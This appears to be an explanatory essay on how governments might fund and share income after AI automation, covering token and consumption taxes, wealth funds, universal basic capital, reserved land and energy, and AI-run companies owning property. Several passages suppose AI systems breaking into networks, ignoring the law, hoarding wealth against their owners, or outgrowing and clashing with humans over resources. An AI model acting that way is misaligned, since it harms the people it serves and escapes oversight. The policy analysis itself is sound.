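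Korinek and Stiglitz see such transfers as a substitute for insurance. Before people knew whether they would be lorry drivers or the inventors of driverless lorries, most would have paid a little to insure against being the driver. No insurer sold that policy, and now that the risk is plain, the premium would be too high.

The profits of AI companies are harder to classify, since they mix rent with a reward for inventing something. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that Bill Gates would have done much differently if he had known the government would take half of everything he made above $10 billion. They also suggest shorter patents, which would lower prices by letting competitors copy inventions sooner but might lead to fewer inventions. The page *Korinek & Stiglitz* on Progress.org, a website for followers of the land-tax campaigner Henry George, warns against treating AI profits like land rent.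 Valuers can estimate what a plot is worth without its buildings, but nobody has an equivalent method for data or online platforms.

Rent from land and natural resources is too small to replace wages today. It is under 5% of income, and 5% of US output is about $6,000 per adult a year. If output grew tenfold and rent's share stayed the same, that would rise to about $60,000, enough to live on unless necessities had become very expensive.

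A land tax could also drive out the people it was meant to help. If machine owners would pay a fortune to fill a flat with servers, a tax on the site's value could exceed everything the resident has. If the government shared the revenue equally, a resident with an average amount of land would get back what she paid, but if it spent the money on something else, she would have to sell.

### Taxes on spending and on AI

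Most governments now depend on taxing work. Irwin and colleagues quote Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most that such taxes could raise, as a share of GDP:

maximum revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. If ε is one half, the limit is 50% of GDP when capital receives a third of income, but under 10% when it receives nine tenths.

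Korinek and Lockwood would first replace taxes on work with taxes on consumption. A constant rate takes the same share whether people spend now or in ten years, so it doesn't discourage saving. It also taxes people who no longer earn anything when they spend their existing fortunes. Whether consumption taxes hurt the poor, as they are often said to, depends on how the revenue is used. Suppose nine people each buy £20,000 of goods a year and a tenth buys £200,000. A 25% tax raises £95,000. Dividing that equally gives each person £9,500, so after tax the nine gain £4,500 each and the tenth loses £40,500.

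A tax on AI services can work as a consumption tax. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the fragments of text that companies use to measure and bill for the use of language models. At a rate of 10%, the tax on a dollar's worth of tokens would be ten cents. Businesses would be exempt when they use AI to make something else, so that the tax doesn't discourage production.

Model companies could under-report their tokens, so the firms that run the data centres would check the count. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use. As a last resort, they would inspect the system from the inside. Irwin and colleagues haven't yet solved the problem of people who run models on their own machines.

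Growiec and colleagues doubt that a token tax would be useful for long. In their model, software eventually becomes so plentiful that it earns almost nothing, while chips and robots become the bottleneck and nearly all income goes to their owners. A tax on software would then raise little. But the model treats software and hardware as separate products. The price of a token also covers chips and electricity, so a real token tax would tax some of the income from hardware.

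A consumption tax fails in a different case, which Korinek and Lockwood call the second stage. If AI systems use most of what they produce to build more AI systems, little is sold to consumers. Governments would then have to tax the machines themselves and decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best annual tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. The table shows the trade-off for machines worth 100 that would otherwise grow by 20% a year.

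| Share of the machines' value taken each year | People receive in the first year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 18 | 78 |
| 15% | 15 | 24 | 40 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A patient society takes 4% and ends up with far more. But if people need 10 to stay alive in the first year, the 4% rule would not provide enough, so a government would have to take more until the machines had multiplied. The rule also assumes that people can still make AI systems pay. It describes what a government should do if it has that control, but gives no reason to expect that it would have it.

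Governments could also charge for the right to build machines. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario for the 2030s, countries cap the production of chips and robots, auction tradable permits and share most of the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". World output in the scenario grows about 200-fold in the decade. The dividend starts at $45,000 per American adult in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*.

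The first payment alone would cost about $12 trillion a year, more than a third of today's US output, so it depends on extraordinary growth within six years. It also depends on an agreement between the United States and China. AI Futures Project recommends the plan but doesn't predict that it will happen.

### Cash, services or shares

Once a government has the money, it can pay everybody in cash (a universal basic income), provide free services, or keep the money in a public wealth fund and share the dividends. It can also give each citizen company shares (universal basic capital). Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare these options by how much control people gain over the machines. With a basic income, people control the machines only as voters in elections. A wealth fund lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves.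 Citizens who own shares can cast those shareholder votes and collect those dividends without going through the state.

Trammell and Ho describe an extreme version of the idea, a switch that would let each citizen shut down some piece of machinery, much as workers can now stop work by striking. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and would be very risky if done badly. But unlike the other schemes, the switch would give people a way to put pressure on whoever stops paying them.

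Growiec and colleagues worked out how several policies would affect income inequality as AI advances. They assumed that the government divides the revenue equally under every policy except universal basic capital.

| Policy | At first | After partial automation | After full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Taxes or permits for chips and robots | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
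| Tax on land or energy | Not modelled | Reduces it somewhat | Reduces it somewhat |
| Consumption tax | Reduces it somewhat | Reduces it somewhat | Reduces it somewhat |
| Token tax | Reduces it, perhaps the most | No lasting effect | No lasting effect |

They favour universal basic capital because it makes both ownership and income more equal, and because the payments grow with the capital. A basic income fixed in pounds or dollars would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy unless the law tied it to output or capital income.

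These results concern inequality, which is a poor guide to whether people have enough. An equal payment to everyone doesn't change inequality as Growiec and colleagues measure it, though the tax that funds it may. If one person has nothing and another has £100,000, giving each of them £10,000 leaves the gap the same, but the first person can now buy food.

When a wealth fund buys its shares matters as much as its size. Paying every American adult $20,000 a year would cost $5.4 trillion. A fund that paid out 4% of its value annually would need $135 trillion, almost double what the whole US stock market was worth at the start of 2026. But if share prices rose tenfold, a fund that had bought a fifth of the market beforehand, for about $14 trillion, would be large enough. Korinek and Lockwood recommend such funds as insurance because they pay most if AI makes capital very profitable. If AI falls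 short of expectations, people would still have their wages.

Shares protect only the people who keep them. Growiec and colleagues say that citizens must not be able to sell or accumulate their basic capital, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. Scientific American's *The Case for ‘Universal Property’* describes the right to Alaska's oil dividend as an equal claim that nobody can buy or sell. Yet Alaska's legislators have been able to cut the dividend. Trammell and Ho mention a ban on borrowing against future basic income payments, which US law already applies to Social Security. The drawback of such rules is that a family can't use its largest asset to raise money in an emergency.

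Song finds that cash is normally at least as good for the recipient as a free service, because the recipient can buy that service or something more useful. Free provision is the cheapest way to guarantee that everyone gets a minimum amount of a particular thing, such as dialysis. It also shifts the risk of rising prices from the recipient to the treasury. If electricity doubles in price, a free hospital visit is still free and the treasury pays more, whereas a cash payment buys less.

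Some cash support can also end up with landlords. In Song's model, moving money from rich to poor raises the price of land if the poor would spend more of each extra pound on land than the rich would. A tax on land rent could recover some of that money.

### Land and energy that nobody may sell

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a more direct protection if AI systems outbid people for necessities. If the law forbade people to transfer their land and energy to AI systems, people could keep using these resources whatever the price, in a kind of human "reservation".

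The ban matters because selling would be tempting. Suppose a family's land grows £10,000 of food a year but could earn £40,000 if it held machines. The family is impatient and discounts the future at 10% a year, so the land is worth £100,000 to it as a farm. A patient buyer who discounts at 4% would pay up to £1 million. If the family invested that £1 million at 4%, it would earn £40,000 a year and could buy more food than it used to grow, unless food prices rose at least fourfold. A ban on sales therefore protects the descendants of families that would spend the money, but it costs a prudent family up to £30,000 a year. Banning sales but allowing short leases would cost prudent families less, though a lease as long as 99 years would have nearly the same effect as a sale.

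Energy needs a different rule because it can be used only once. Korinek and Stiglitz propose permanent rights to a regular supply, which might mean a fixed number of kilowatt-hours a year for each person. A government could instead pay people an income that rises with the prices of land and energy.

Raising payments in line with average inflation might not be enough to support poor people. Kulveit and colleagues expect that basic resources could become unaffordable while entertainment becomes cheap or almost free. Suppose food, housing and energy, which make up 40% of the average household's budget, triple in price while everything else falls by 90%. The average household's cost of living rises by 26%, but a poor person who spends £8,000 of a £10,000 payment on those necessities now needs £24,200 for the same life. Tying the payment to average prices would raise it to only £12,600, while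 tying it to the price of necessities would raise it to £30,000.

Reserving enough energy for people should be easy if supply grows, since people use only a tiny fraction as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight. Reserving enough land would be harder because farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land. A reserve large enough to feed everyone would keep machines off much of it.

*AI 2040* goes further by keeping most of the planet's land out of the robot economy. The forum post *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* asks whether these preserves are for nature or for people to live in, and what happens to the economic activity that physical humans need. Preserves where farming is banned would protect wildlife but would not provide food for people.

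A limit on total resource use wouldn't secure people's share either. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) recommends such caps because more efficient machines tend to increase consumption. It also recommends wealth taxes and a basic income. Without these, a cap on electricity could leave households worse off, because they would be competing with the same rich bidders for less of it.

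Reserved resources can support people who do no work, but they become harder to protect as machines improve. If reserved land could earn four times as much with machines on it, someone will always be willing to offer a government part of the extra income to release it. Many English villagers lost their grazing rights to enclosure in a similar way.

### Whether AI systems may own property

Reserving land for people works only if AI systems can't acquire it some other way, and some legal scholars want to bring AI systems closer to owning property. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run, which could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name.

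Their main reason is liability. When a group of AI systems breaks into a computer network, it may be impossible to say which one did it, and some of them may no longer exist. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, which an AI system would need to spend the company's money or sign on its behalf. Courts could then trace an action to the company and its human owners. A fine would also set back the company's AI managers, because they would need money and computing power for whatever they wanted to achieve. Arbel and colleagues stress that this works whether or not the systems are conscious.

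They expect badly run A-corps to waste their resources and disappear, leaving those that guard their resources carefully. That should make the survivors respond to fines. It may also favour AI managers that are good at holding on to wealth, even when owners want a dividend. Human ownership is a safeguard, but only to the extent that owners can get money out.

Giving AI systems full property rights would go further. Guive Assadi argues for this on the grounds that AI systems that own property would have reason to protect everyone's. But their holdings could grow much faster than people's. If people start with 99% of all capital and it grows by 3% a year, while the AI systems' 1% grows by 20%, the AI systems own more after about 30 years. People would be more than twice as rich by then, so at first their decline would only be relative. Growiec and colleagues describe this as a dual economy,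 in which the human part eventually becomes a negligible share. They warn that the two parts could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals.

A government could also set ownership rules by type of property, for example by letting AI-run companies own chips and bank accounts but only rent land. People would then receive the rent, as they do in the version of Korinek's island that supports the most people. None of this would bind an AI system that could ignore the law, and Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that their proposal assumes AI systems wouldn't do so.

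### Countries that compete for AI companies

Land can't be moved, but data centres and profits can. Suppose a data centre makes a profit of £100 million a year, which one country taxes at 30% and its neighbour at 10%. Moving to the neighbour saves the owner £20 million a year in tax, so the owner will move even if running the data centre there costs £10 million a year more. In that case, the first country can't charge much over 20% without losing the data centre.

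Companies can sometimes lower their taxes without moving any buildings. Irwin and colleagues describe how multinationals transfer ownership of their software to subsidiaries in low-tax countries and record the profits there. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, which limits this, but in January 2026 they exempted American-based groups from its main rules.

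Countries without leading AI companies face a more basic problem. Growiec and colleagues show that if foreigners receive the income from a country's AI and machines, its inhabitants may become both more equal and poorer. In their equations, the effect on inhabitants is the same if the income goes to AI systems that own themselves.

A token tax would help because the country where people use the AI would collect it. But Irwin and colleagues recognise that the countries with the leading AI companies might block such taxes. Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks over it. A wealth fund could also help because it can buy foreign shares.

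### Owners who influence the rules

Barnett and colleagues don't expect the rich to prevent redistribution. They argue that campaign spending has only small effects on voters, and that if the rich had their way, progressive taxes and large welfare programmes would not exist. Public social spending in developed countries has risen over the past hundred years from under 10% of GDP to between 15% and 35%.

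That is good evidence about societies in which the rich needed workers, taxpayers and often soldiers, but weaker evidence about one in which they don't. The essay compares people after full automation to Qatari citizens, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce and can retire at 50 on generous pensions. But the comparison is encouraging only for people whose government treats them as Qatar treats its citizens, not its migrants.

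Trammell and Ho think that support for people could still last. Rich people already pay for the courts and tax officials that pursue any rich person who cheats, and this doesn't require the poor to be useful. But a shock could upset the arrangement, or the rich could agree on different terms among themselves.

Korinek and Stiglitz add that innovators as a group would be wise to support redistribution, because workers who lose out have good reason to oppose new technology. Each innovator alone, however, does better by lobbying for a tax exemption. Some AI companies do call for such policies. OpenAI published a blueprint this year that proposes robot taxes and a public wealth fund, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, public wealth fund*, but supporting a tax in principle commits a company to little until the rate is set.

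Owners could escape most of the cost of a basic income without abolishing it, by keeping the payments growing more slowly than their profits. Growiec and colleagues expect them to lobby for this. If payments rose by 2% a year after inflation while the economy grew by 10%, recipients would be almost 50% better off after twenty years, but their share of the economy would have fallen by nearly four fifths. Perhaps few of them would object. But if land and energy prices rose faster than the payments, the same 2% increases would leave recipients short of food and heating.

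Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass token taxes while they still have reasons to look after citizens. A later government could repeal such a tax with a single vote. Shares held in citizens' own names would be harder to take back, because every shareholder could sue, as long as courts could still enforce their rulings.
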